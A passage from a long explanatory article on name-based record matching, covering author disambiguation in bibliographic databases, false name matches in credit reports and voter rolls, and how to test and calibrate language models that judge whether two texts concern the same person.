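| Lumping error | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Splitting error | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| B-cubed precision | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| B-cubed recall | 0.94 | 0.36 |

The lumping error fell by more than four fifths, but the profiles were more numerous without being purer: B-cubed precision hardly changed and pairwise precision fell slightly. A splitting error of 0.79 corresponds to an author's papers being spread across four or five profiles. The open version has citation links for 93% of papers, but the researchers turned these off to isolate the effect of the missing text, so a system that used them might do better.

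When it had less information, BOND mostly kept papers separate, which amounts to claiming that they have different authors rather than abstaining. A language model that treated limited evidence this way would tell users that two people exist when there is only one.

Some bibliometricians consider it worse to miss a researcher's paper than to credit one wrongly. Giuffrida, D'Angelo and Abramo (2011) took this view in *A heuristic approach to author name disambiguation in bibliometrics databases*, where they wanted to assess Italian universities by the output of their staff. They started from an official list of about 62,500 academics, matched each signature with everyone on the list it could fit, then removed candidates step by step.

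A 2004 physics paper had an author listed as "C. Lamberti". The candidates on the list were Claudio, a bioengineer in Bologna; Carlo, a physical chemist in Turin; and Maria Carla, an economic historian in Turin. The paper's addresses included both cities, so all three passed the first filter. The second removed the historian because her field did not fit a physics journal. The last selected Carlo because physical chemists publish in physics more often than bioengineers do.

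In a hand-checked sample, the method had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 93.8%. Despite the stated priority, it missed more papers (40) than it wrongly assigned (28). In 16 of the 40 missed papers, the authors had named a different employer, typically a hospital instead of their university.

Giuffrida and colleagues call these rates fully adequate for large-scale research assessment. An error rate of one wrong assignment in 23 may do little harm to the ranking of a university with thousands of papers, but it is about 18 times the hospital matcher's default error rate. The method also cannot separate people with the same name, university and field, so it treats them as one person. This affects only 0.043% of Italian academics.

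The Leiden method, by contrast, tends to split an author's work across several profiles when evidence is limited. D'Angelo and van Eck repaired the splits for 615 randomly chosen Italian academics by checking names and cities against an official list, and achieved precision and recall above 96%. This supports the argument that split profiles can be repaired, at least where such a list exists.

### One system, many error rates

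Schulz and colleagues report a precision of 88% and a recall of 87% for Web of Science. Because they were studying the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, they measured recall by how much of each person's h-index the profile reproduced. Missing a rarely cited paper therefore did not lower recall. They considered the rates good enough for studying the h-index, though precision was lower for more common names.

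They also checked the same system in other ways, with quite different results:

- Among profiles in which at least two papers gave a second initial, an average of 95.4% of those papers had the profile's most common one.
- Students judged pairs of papers that the system had put together. They confirmed all 94 pairs on which they reached a verdict, but they could skip the hard ones.
- Papers with the same author name and email address should be in one profile. On average, 98.1% of them were.
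- The researchers mixed the papers of two randomly chosen names. Only 18 of the resulting 26,887 clusters contained both names, but two random people seldom work in the same field, so this is an easy test.

Some other studies report error rates below 1% or 2%. Schulz and colleagues do not claim error rates that low for their system, because they cannot assume that their reference data are much more accurate than that.

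Kim (2018), in *Evaluating Author Name Disambiguation for Digital Libraries*, found an even wider range for DBLP, a computer science database that combines algorithms with checks by its staff. As a baseline, Kim treated everyone with the same surname and initials as one person. These are averages over groups of similar names, from data of September 2017:

| Test set | DBLP precision | DBLP recall | Precision with initials only |
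|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a registered identifier | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.959 |
| Only the shared names in that set | 0.851 | 0.983 | 0.739 |
| Hand-labelled, same surname and first initial | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.421 |
| Hand-labelled, identical full names | 0.518 | 0.933 | 0.414 |

On the first set, even matching by initials is right 96% of the time, so a score of 0.997 shows little skill. On the last set, about half of the pairs of papers that DBLP attributes to one person come from two different people. The rows use the same database and differ only in the names. An evaluation of a language model that drew people at random could go wrong in the same way, because most of them would have no namesake in the test.

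One remedy is to use several kinds of reference data. Kim reports that Vetle Torvik and Neil Smalheiser, who matched 15.3 million medical papers to their authors in 2009, used six kinds, including researchers' own profiles, grant records and self-citations. Their approach is closer to the hospital matcher than most, since it builds on a model that estimates the probability that two papers have the same author.

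### Chinese names in Latin letters

The 100 most common family names cover about 87% of China's population, and Chinese names have no middle initials to tell people apart. International databases remove more information by writing the names in pinyin, the standard romanization. She et al. cite a 2011 count in which the name "Y. Wang" appeared on 11 papers a day, more than any other scientist's name.

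To measure how much romanization hurts author matching, they sorted the same physics papers by author twice, once with names in Chinese characters and the original Chinese text, and once with pinyin names and translated text. Their method attributes two papers with the same author name to one person if the papers share a co-author, have similar affiliations or content, or if one cites the other.

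| | Characters | Pinyin |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct names | 81,177 | 68,601 |
| Names that the method assigns to several people | 13,580 | 14,467 |
| People found | 106,411 | 99,222 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.953 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Pinyin thus removed about 12,600 distinctions between names, and the method found about 7,200 fewer people. Evidence other than the name made up for some of the loss. The two versions assigned exactly the same papers to 87% of the people identified from characters. Even with characters, one name in six still seemed to belong to several people.

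The precision and recall figures are weaker evidence. They come from the 80 pairs that the two native speakers judged, and a fall from 1.00 to 0.953 corresponds to just two wrong merges. The names in each pair had identical characters, so the test included no pair like 王伟 and 王威, which differ in characters but are both "Wang Wei" in pinyin. It therefore probably understates the errors that pinyin causes.

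Co-authors are less useful evidence here too, because a "Li Wei" listed on both papers may also be two people. She and her colleagues suggest that journals print names in both scripts. A language model that finds an English page and a Chinese page about a "Wang Wei" could already look for the characters before deciding that the pages concern one person. Different characters would be strong evidence against a match, while the same characters would leave some doubt.

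### What a language model adds

*LEAD* tests whether a language model can help link Italy's official register of academics to author profiles in Scopus in cases that are hard for other methods. For example, the register lists two associate professors called Davide Rossi at the University of Bologna, one in electronics and one in computer science. A search of Scopus by name and city returns both men's profiles for either of them.

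The simplest good method uses the works that a candidate profile cites. One Rossi profile cited 2,393 works, and electronics academics elsewhere in Italy had also cited 2,206 of them, or 92%. For the other profile, the overlap was 27 of 470, or 6%. The method accepts a profile if the overlap exceeds 15%, so it correctly matches the first profile to the electronics professor and rejects the second.

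The researchers compared this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that read each candidate's affiliations, paper titles and keywords and answered yes or no. They tested 606 difficult pairings, of which 394 were correct. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | Correct pairings accepted, of 394 | Wrong pairings accepted, of 212 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation overlap | 366 | 13 | 2 |
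| Language model | 354 | 8 | 5,381 |
| Language model, told the overlap | 364 | 11 | 4,602 |
| Language model only where the overlap is below 15% | 383 | 15 | 1,842 |

Used alone, the language model made fewer false matches but missed more true ones, and took over 2,000 times as long. It was most useful for rechecking pairings that citation overlap had rejected. Of these 227 pairings, 28 were true matches. The model correctly accepted 17 of those 28 and wrongly accepted only 2 of the other 199. In one of the 17, an academic had two Scopus profiles, one with 14 papers and one with a single paper, and their overlaps were 4% and 2%. The titles and keywords evidently gave the model more information than such short reference lists could.

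More evidence did not always help. When the researchers also gave the model a guess at the candidate's field, based on co-authors, its recall fell from 90% to 85%. They warned in the prompt that the guess might be wrong, but the model apparently still rejected good matches because of it.

In the final arrangement, the model never reviews the pairings that citation overlap accepts, so the 13 false matches there remain. The researchers also chose the 15% threshold on the same 606 pairings they used for the results, which probably inflates the scores a little. They gave the model one candidate at a time, although they asked it whether this was the "best match". Given both Rossi profiles together, it could have identified the one that fitted much better. Since the model answered only yes or no, the experiment provides no information about calibration.

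### Who registers

ORCID is a registry that gives each researcher a unique number to put on their papers. If two papers carry the same number, they share an author, and nobody has to guess from the name. This makes ORCID an attractive source of correct answers for tests. Kim's first test set contained over 700,000 signatures from about 116,000 registered authors, far more than anyone could label by hand.

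But researchers choose whether to register for ORCID. D'Angelo and van Eck note that coverage is too low and varies by country and field. She and colleagues add that people who have stopped publishing and senior researchers who built their careers before such identifiers existed are less likely to have one. A test based on ORCID therefore contains mostly active researchers, who tend to have full names, recent affiliations and many co-authors on record. It omits many of the people who are hardest to identify in databases, just as the family trees in the census dispute omitted men who had died.

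Other reference lists have a similar bias. The Google Scholar profiles that Schulz and colleagues used over-represent active researchers, and Italy's register gives Scopus numbers only for academics on doctoral boards, about 35% of the total. Error rates measured on these lists may be accurate for the people on them but are probably too low for everyone else. A language model trained on ORCID matches could be well calibrated for registered scientists but overconfident about retired ones who never registered.

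Researchers' own publication lists also contain mistakes. At the University of Milan, researchers enter their papers in an archive and librarians check them. Before comparing their results with this archive, Giuffrida and colleagues had to remove 271 duplicates and 674 entries that wrongly named Web of Science as their source, out of 13,428 entries. In Australia, where publication lists affected university funding, auditors found an error rate of 34% in the lists submitted in 1997.

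## Credit files, watchlists and voter rolls matched by name

A researcher may not mind much if their profile includes a stranger's papers, but a false match does more harm when organizations use it to decide whether someone can borrow money, get a job or stay on the electoral roll. The person harmed may not know that the match exists. American credit bureaus, background-check companies and state election officials have all matched people using little more than a name, and courts and researchers have examined the results.

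### A terrorist alert on a credit report

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman refused to sell to him because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy the car in her name. The credit report came from TransUnion, one of the three large American credit bureaus, and carried an alert that his name matched one on a list kept by OFAC, an office of the US Treasury. The people on the list are terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and doing business with them is generally illegal.

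TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). For tax liens and bankruptcies, the company required at least one more identifier, such as an address or a birth date, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020). Ramirez's credit report gave his birth year as 1976. It also gave the birth dates of the two men on the watchlist whose names supposedly matched his, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. Comparing the dates could have ruled out both men.

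TransUnion already knew about the problem. Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, had sued in 2005 because the company had matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. A jury awarded her $800,000, which the judge cut to $150,000. In 2010 another appeals court upheld the result and pointed out that TransUnion could have checked birth dates. The company still didn't check them. It began to require identical spelling and changed the wording of its alerts from "match" to "potential match". (The alert on Ramirez's report, three months later, still read "matches".)

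According to the Ninth Circuit, the stricter spelling rule cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. If this means that the software wrongly flagged one consumer in 200, and if one credit applicant in a million is really on the list, a million applicants would produce about 5,000 false alerts and one correct one. A "potential match" would be correct about 0.02% of the time. The real figure may have been lower, because TransUnion could not show that any alert it had sold was correct.

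Checking birth dates would have removed nearly all of these errors. If adults' birth years are spread evenly over 60 years, requiring birth years to match to within one year would cut the 5,000 false alerts to about 250, and requiring the full date to match would leave fewer than one.

### Who could claim damages

Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter about an OFAC alert between January and July 2011. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of information about the person a report concerns. A jury found that TransUnion had willfully broken this rule and two others, and awarded each person about $7,300. The awards totaled more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million.

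The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. It ruled that a federal court can award damages only to people who have suffered concrete harm, even if a company has broken a law meant to protect them. In the seven months covered by the suit, TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 people. The majority compared their harm to defamation and allowed their claim about accuracy. It compared the alerts in the other 6,332 people's files to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. These people could not get damages merely for the risk that TransUnion would later send out their reports, though a serious and imminent risk can justify a court order to prevent the harm.

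TransUnion argued that calling someone a "potential match" was literally true. The majority answered that being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labelled a terrorist. It was deciding who could sue, so the case doesn't show how courts would treat a more informative hedge. But a reader can't tell from "potential" whether the probability is 0.02% or 60%, and the salesman refused the sale because of the alert.

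Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to accurate procedures, and that violating it was enough of an injury to sue. He also thought the rest of the group faced sufficient risk, since creditors had received false alerts about nearly a quarter of its members in just seven months. The people excluded argued that their damages claim covered 46 months, so creditors had probably seen many of their reports outside those seven. The majority called this a serious argument but said they should have proved it at trial. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a law review critique, describes the ruling as arguably a major blow to enforcing privacy laws in federal courts.

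The distinction between storing an error and publishing it also applies to language models. A model that has mixed up two people with the same name harms neither of them until it answers a question. But the ruling is about compensation, and developers still have good reason to look for stored errors, since correcting them before anyone asks is the only way to prevent the harm.

### The advisory opinion on names

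In November 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces the Fair Credit Reporting Act, issued an advisory opinion that matching people to records by first and last name alone does not meet the Act's accuracy standard (*Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures*, 2021). The CFPB's main reason was that too many people share names. The 2010 census counted more than 2.4 million people called Smith, and one court put the number of Americans called David Smith at over 125,000.

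The CFPB also expected the errors to affect some groups more than others. A quarter of Hispanic Americans share 26 surnames, while a quarter of non-Hispanic white Americans share 319. A company that applies the same name-matching rule to everyone will therefore probably make more false matches for Hispanic applicants. The agency had similar concerns about Black and Asian applicants.

The opinion did not specify any combination of details that is always enough to identify someone. In a press release, the CFPB warned that matching on a name and a birth date could also identify the wrong person. It had already settled in 2019 with a company it accused of matching job applicants to criminal records by name and either birth date or address. In 2015 it acted against a company that let employers leave out applicants' middle names.

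Stricter matching can mean losing information. After a settlement with more than thirty state attorneys general, the three large credit bureaus agreed that from July 2017 a public record would need a name, an address and either a birth date or a Social Security number. They removed records that lacked these details, and from April 2018 they stopped reporting civil judgments and tax liens. This keeps other people's debts off a person's report, but a lender who relies on these reports will also miss some debts that the borrower does owe.

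The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawals were not necessarily final because the agency was still reviewing its guidance.

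The withdrawal did not change the Act or overturn the Cortez ruling. When the CFPB published the opinion, its director said it was nothing new, since courts had repeatedly found name-only matching inadequate (CFPB (2021)). A consumer law group, NCLC (2025), advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn documents in court. But the courts may not all agree. The credit reporting industry's trade association, CDIA (2021), lists a law firm's note about a 2020 appeal ruling that, according to the note's title, permits companies to report "unmatched" criminal records.

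### How many strangers share a name and a birth date

The Interstate Crosscheck Program, a group of American states that shared voter registrations, compared birth dates as well as names. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million. The next year it publicly reported 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states.

A name and a birth date together seem precise, but a large population produces many coincidences. If n people share a name and their births are spread evenly over D dates, then

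expected coincidental pairs = n(n − 1) / (2D).

Eighty years contain about 29,200 dates, which gives:

| People with the name | Others with the same name and birth date, per person | Coincidental pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 1,700 |
| 125,000 | 4.3 | 268,000 |

A typical David Smith would share his birth date with about four others, but for a name that only fifty people have, a birth date is nearly conclusive. Matching on name and birth date can therefore work in one town and fail in a national database.

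Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, used this kind of calculation to estimate how many Americans voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. They sorted votes into groups with the same first name, surname and birth year. In each group, they counted the pairs with the same birthday and subtracted the number that chance would produce:

estimated double votes = (m − c) / (1 − s).

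Here m is the number of pairs found and s is the probability that two different people in the group share a birthday, roughly 1/365. The expected number of coincidences, c, is the number of pairs in the group multiplied by s. Suppose 200 voters called Michael Brown were born in 1970. They form 19,900 pairs, so chance alone should produce 54.5 pairs with the same birthday. If the file contains 58 such pairs, the estimate is about 3.5 double votes, but the method cannot be used to identify which pairs those are.

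In a file of 104 million votes, Goel and colleagues found 763,133 pairs with the same name and birth date. They estimated that 21,724 of these pairs were double votes and that the other 97% were different people who happened to match. About one voter in 70 shared a name and birth date with another voter in the file.

Coincidences are more common than the simple formula implies, because the names parents choose vary with fashion and season. Many women called June, for example, were born in June. An earlier method that assumed each name was equally popular every year would have found about 200,000 double votes in the same file, roughly ten times as many.

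Goel and colleagues also left out votes by people whose recorded birthday was the first of a month. These made up 14% of the records, compared with the roughly 3% expected by chance, because some officials enter the first of the month when they don't know the date. If two records share such a placeholder, the match may only mean that both birthdays were unknown.

Clerical errors can also look like fraud. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed next to his old registration in South Carolina. The estimate, scaled up to all 129 million voters, was about one double vote per 4,000 voters. But if officials wrongly recorded a vote for 1.3% of unused registrations, those errors would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. An audit in Philadelphia found an error rate of about 1%, which, if typical, would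 lower the estimate to one in 13,000.

### Legitimate votes lost per double vote prevented

To test their estimate, Goel and colleagues obtained the pairs that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa. In 34,900 of the 2012 pairs, both states had recorded the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. Two strangers have the same four digits only about one time in 10,000, so the digits show fairly reliably which pairs are one person:

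| Registrations used to vote in 2012 | Digits agree | Digits differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier one | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later or undated one | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

About 74% of these pairs were one person registered in two states, but only 0.5% were among pairs in which both registrations had been used to vote. Votes under both registrations are strong evidence against a match, because very few people vote twice, while two strangers often both vote. Both registrations were used to vote in 0.027% of true matches and 16.6% of the other pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 600. An official who assumed that every pair had a 74% chance of being one person would greatly overestimate that chance for the pairs that look like fraud.

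An Indiana law required local officials to cancel a registration if another state had a later one with the same name and birth date. Goel and colleagues estimated that cancelling the earlier registration would impede more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Their 2012 figures are 2,542 legitimate votes impeded and 7 double votes prevented, or 363 to 1. This ratio is imprecise because it depends on only seven double votes. The 2014 figures, 2,018 and 9, give 224 to 1. Even if double voting were ten times as common as the 2012 data suggest, the ratio would be about 36 to 1.

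The digits agreed in all 2,542 cases, so the two registrations in each case probably did belong to one person, and the legitimate votes in this estimate do not come from false matches. The mistake would be to assume that the later registration date marks the person's current home. Someone who moves away and then returns may get the old registration back with its original date, and some states record when a voter last changed a registration rather than when it began. A language model can similarly link two pages about Daniel Reeve correctly and then report the job he left.

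If officials cancelled the earlier registration in every pair, whether or not the digits agreed, they would also impede voters who had been falsely matched with someone else. These are the 1,678 who voted on the earlier registration and one voter in each of the 1,476 pairs where both people voted. Including them brings the ratio to about 800 to 1. Crosscheck recommended cancelling only if the digits agreed and the middle names were consistent, but for 65% of the Iowa pairs at least one state had no digits to compare.

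The Heritage Foundation's *The Double Voting Problem*, which calls for more states to compare their rolls, approvingly quotes an Iowa official's remark that "One fraudulent vote is too many." Goel and colleagues cite a Democratic legislator who said much the same about disenfranchising one person. Each speaker considered only one of the two errors. Under the rule used for hospital records, which weighs errors by the harm they do, cancelling the earlier registrations would be worthwhile only if a double vote did several hundred times as much harm as blocking a legitimate vote.

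### When false alarms are worth having

Tolerating many false alarms in a first screening can be reasonable. Lenders can face harsh fines for dealing with a person on the OFAC list, and such people are so rare that even a good test will mostly flag people who aren't on it. A false alarm also does little harm if it only leads someone to look at an identity document. If missing a listed person is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary check, a check is worthwhile whenever the probability that the customer is the listed person exceeds about 0.01%. That would justify checking the hypothetical alerts described earlier, which had a 0.02% chance of being correct. TransUnion explained in its letter to consumers that financial institutions must verify whether a customer with a potential match is the person on the list.

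This argument depends on somebody doing the check. When an alert might have justified a look at Ramirez's driving licence, the Nissan salesman refused to check and would not sell him the car. Whoever sets the threshold also has to count the harm to people like Ramirez. TransUnion charged extra for reports with the alerts, while the people it wrongly flagged suffered most of the harm. The same innocent person also triggers the false name match again at the next bank or dealership. Treasury officials warned TransUnion in 2010 that a product without basic checks could "create more confusion than clarity".

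Most of the false alarms were also avoidable. A conflicting birth date is weaker evidence here than in hospital records, because a listed person might lie about the date or the list might contain only part of it, as it did for one of the men matched with Ramirez. But someone willing to lie about a birth date can also give a false name, which would defeat TransUnion's method.

### Rates, procedures and corrections

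Britain's statistics office set numerical limits for linking its census because it needed an accurate total. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets no such limits but requires reasonable procedures, and whether a procedure is reasonable depends partly on what evidence the company could have used. TransUnion was held liable despite a false-positive rate of 0.5%, because it had birth dates and ignored them. A company with a higher error rate might comply if no better evidence existed.

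A standard of this kind suits cases where one person bears the harm, because a low average error rate doesn't help someone who is wrongly matched, as Ramirez was. But it is hard to tell whether a procedure works without measuring its error rate. TransUnion sold its alerts for years without evidence that any were correct.

The Act also lets people see their files so they can correct errors. When Ramirez asked for his, TransUnion sent a copy without the alert. A separate letter the next day mentioned the possible match but did not explain how to dispute it. He got the alert removed only after consulting a lawyer. Many of the 6,332 people whose reports stayed with TransUnion may never have known about their alerts.

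Voters who find a problem at the polling station have a better remedy. They can cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count if the voter proves eligible. Goel and colleagues mention 105 people who had to cast one in a state election because the poll book wrongly showed that they had already voted. This remedy works because the person affected is present when the error matters. A language model usually describes somebody to a third party, and the person described may find out only after the damage, as in the suits over AI summaries. A right to correction is therefore a weak safeguard for model answers unless the model also compares the identifying details it has before making an accusation.

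## Training and testing a language model on matching problems

A model that compares identifying details before accusing someone also needs a sound estimate of the probability of a match. Researchers have evaluated such estimates from small matching models and have trained language models to give calibrated probabilities on general questions. Nobody appears to have trained a general-purpose chatbot to state how likely it is that two texts concern the same person. A design for this is therefore a proposal, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

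### Confidence scores from a small matcher

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, a study from the University of Groningen, tested RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that classifies text but does not chat. The researchers trained it on pairs of records about products, scientific publications, songs or companies, with each pair labeled as describing the same thing or not. The publication and song records also came in a "dirty" version, in which details were often in the wrong field. For each new pair, the model gave a probability that both records described the same thing.

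To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the pairs into bins by stated probability. They compared the average probability in each bin with the share of its pairs that really matched. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |m − p|

Here n is the number of pairs in a bin, N is the number of all pairs, m is the share of the bin's pairs that match, and p is the bin's average stated probability. An invented example with 100 pairs and two bins:

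| Stated probability | Pairs | True matches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 4 (5%) | 3 points |
| 98% | 20 | 17 (85%) | 13 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.05. RoBERTa's results, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Records | F1 | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Largest gap in any bin, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 98.8 | 0.0041 | 0.0036 | 0.78 |
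| Publications, dirty | 98.9 | 0.0043 | 0.0038 | 0.69 |
| Products | 90.8 | 0.0193 | 0.0147 | 0.93 |
| Songs | 90.5 | 0.0391 | 0.0352 | 0.31 |
| Songs, dirty | 91.5 | 0.0410 | 0.0377 | 0.35 |
| Companies | 82.8 | 0.0552 | 0.0424 | 0.54 |

(The study's abstract gives the range as 0.0043 to 0.0552, but the lowest figure in its results is slightly below 0.0043.) About 18% of the company matches that the model declared were false, even though the largest average error, for companies, was only 5.5 points.

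Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence after training. It converts each probability to log odds, divides by a temperature T, and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50% but never past it, so the model's decisions stay the same. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 10 on a separate set of labelled pairs and kept the one with the lowest ECE. For products, the best T averaged 2.24, which turns 99% into 89% and 60% into 55%. The method cut the ECE by 8.05% to 23.83%. Two other methods, which average several slightly different predictions, did not help consistently.

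### Pairs that an average hides

RoBERTa gave most pairs a probability close to 0% or 100%, so these pairs dominate the expected calibration error (ECE). In the product data, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual match rate was two points, but in one bin it was 93 points. Bins like that contain so few pairs that one unexpected result can produce a huge gap, so the 93-point figure is not a reliable estimate. People who share a name may also make up a small group, so a low ECE could hide poor calibration on them.

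Suppose a test contains 10,000 pairs, of which 100 have identical names. The model gives each of these 100 a 95% probability of matching, but only half of them match. If it is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the ECE is at most 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045, about as low as RoBERTa's best results. The ECE could be even lower if the model were underconfident on other pairs in the same bin, because that would cancel some of the error. To see the 45-point gap, one would have to calculate the calibration error separately for the pairs with identical names.

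Averages can also hide which kind of error a model makes. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked five models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to one person. They wrote the names in Latin letters or in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. With questions in Marathi and both names in Devanagari, two of the models did as follows:

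| | True matches accepted | Different people accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5% | 0.2% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 91.8% | 74.8% | 59% |

The two models have similar overall accuracy, but the first would split nearly everyone's record in two, and the second would merge the records of most pairs of different people. Qwen recognized 35.1% of the true matches in Latin letters, four times as many as in Devanagari.

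Gopal and colleagues fixed much of Qwen's problem by adding one constant to the log odds of every answer. On 120 people held back for testing, the share of true matches that Qwen accepted rose from 6% to 81%, while the false-match rate rose from 1% to 5%. Adding a constant to the log odds is equivalent to changing the prior, so the model had most of the information it needed but started from far too low a probability of a match. A false-match rate of 5% would still be much too high for making accusations.

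A name's script may matter more than its origin. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that when names in English prompts were written in Latin letters, models recalled facts roughly equally well whichever language the names came from. A test should therefore vary script and origin separately.

### A test for language models

Each item in the proposed test contains two short texts that mention a name, such as a court report and a university profile. The model first states the probability that both texts concern the same entity. It then answers "same", "different" or "can't tell", knowing the penalty for each kind of mistake. Asking the two questions separately avoids the problem with MHER, whose scoring penalizes a model for calling a pair ambiguous.

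The test needs at least four kinds of items:

- Identical names. Some of these pairs should be matches and others not, so that neither "same" nor "different" is a safe answer.
- Varied evidence. Each pair appears in several versions, first with names only and then with an occupation, a city or a birth date added. The probability should move a lot for a birth date and little for a city.
- Absent entities. The model sees several candidates and must spread 100% among them and "none of these". In some items, the right person is not on the list.
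- Organizations. These need a rule about what counts as one entity, since a branch and a subsidiary may share a name but differ in law.

For organizations, official registers can supply the right answers. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, used the registration numbers of French companies that had won public contracts. They showed models one or more records of a company and asked whether a new record, with only a name, city and postcode, belonged to it. Six open models wrongly accepted records from different companies with similar names 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points more often after seeing sixteen records than after seeing one. For Claude Sonnet 5, false matches rose from 0.5% to 24.5%, and the share of true matches it accepted rose from 11% to 71%.

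The open models mostly became more likely to accept any record, and only slightly better at telling the companies apart. One wrong record also made further errors more likely. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 31% of new records from a particular wrong company when it was given four correct records, and 55% when one of the four already came from that company. Bibliographic databases merge different authors through similar chains of errors. The number of false matches did not grow in Czech and Bulgarian data, where each record had a full address that nearly identified the company. A test should therefore include profiles of different sizes, particularly when each document identifies its subject only weakly.

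The probability that a pair matches also depends on the proportion of matches among all pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a test match, and a certain pattern of evidence is nine times as common among matches as among non-matches. A pair with that evidence has a 90% probability of matching. If only one pair in ten matches when people use the model, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same evidence justifies only 50%. A model that learned its probabilities from the test would then be badly overconfident. The instructions should state how the pairs were chosen or, better, give the number of people with each name, so that the model has to work out the prior.

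Evaluators should report false matches, missed matches and abstentions separately, along with the Brier score and the ECE. They should break these down by how common the name is, its origin and script, and whether it belongs to a person or an organization. This breakdown requires many test items. If a model makes no false matches on 300 pairs of different people, its true false-match rate is probably below 1%. Testing twenty groups of names to that standard would take 6,000 such pairs.

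A developer should run the same test on a conventional matcher. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), the probabilities from Fellegi and Sunter's method were well calibrated on voter records from North Carolina. If a language model did no better than the conventional matcher on pairs with structured details, a developer could use the language model only to extract those details from the text, then match them with the older method.

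### Namesakes as test material

*Namesakes* (Vasilyev, Altun and colleagues, 2021) could supply some of the items. It contains 58,862 mentions of people, places and organizations with ambiguous names, taken from 4,148 Wikipedia articles, other Wikipedia pages that link to them, and the news. Six annotators labelled the mentions in the articles, and the researchers kept a label only if at least five agreed. The annotators marked 7,417 mentions as referring to someone or something else with the same name as the article's subject, or a similar one, often a relative of the subject.

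The news part is the most useful for testing. It has 1,000 articles, each with one mention to identify and between three and ten candidates from Wikipedia. In 724 of the articles, the mention referred to none of the entities in the collection, so these articles provide the items in which the right entity is absent. Pairing each article with each of its candidates would produce at least 3,000 pairs, of which 276 match. That proportion of matches is closer to real searches than an even split.

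Namesakes alone would not be enough. All 4,148 entities have Wikipedia articles, so a current model has probably read about most of them and could answer from memory. The 1,000 news mentions use only a few dozen different names. No label marks a pair as having too little evidence. When a mention refers to nobody on the list, the label doesn't identify the person, so two articles about unlisted people, as in the Reeve case, can't form a pair with a known answer. Company registers could fill part of this gap, and researcher identifiers such as ORCID could help with scientists, though many have never registered.

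### When answering pays

Researchers have trained language models to judge identity, but for narrow tasks. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to train them to match database records. *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) trained one to answer the question "Is the following paper written by this scholar?" and used another part of the system to produce a confidence between 0 and 1. Neither kind of model has to decide what to tell a user about an unfamiliar person who shares a name with someone it recognizes. Training a model to do that requires a reward that makes abstaining worthwhile when the evidence is weak.

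Most tests do the opposite. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under their proposal to state a required confidence t in the prompt, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns one and an abstention none. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Their paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

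Suppose a right link earns 1 point and a wrong link loses 20. If p is the probability that the two texts are about the same person, linking them earns p − 20(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p exceeds 20/21, or about 95%, the same threshold implied by the penalties for the hospital matcher's errors.

A rule that rewards only links would teach a model nothing about when to answer "different". One could add a point for each correct separation and deduct 4 for a wrong one, which makes "different" worthwhile below 20%:

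| Probability of a match | Answer "same" | Answer "different" | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.95 | +0.75 | 0 | Different |
| 30% (Daniel Reeve) | −13.7 | −0.5 | 0 | Abstain |
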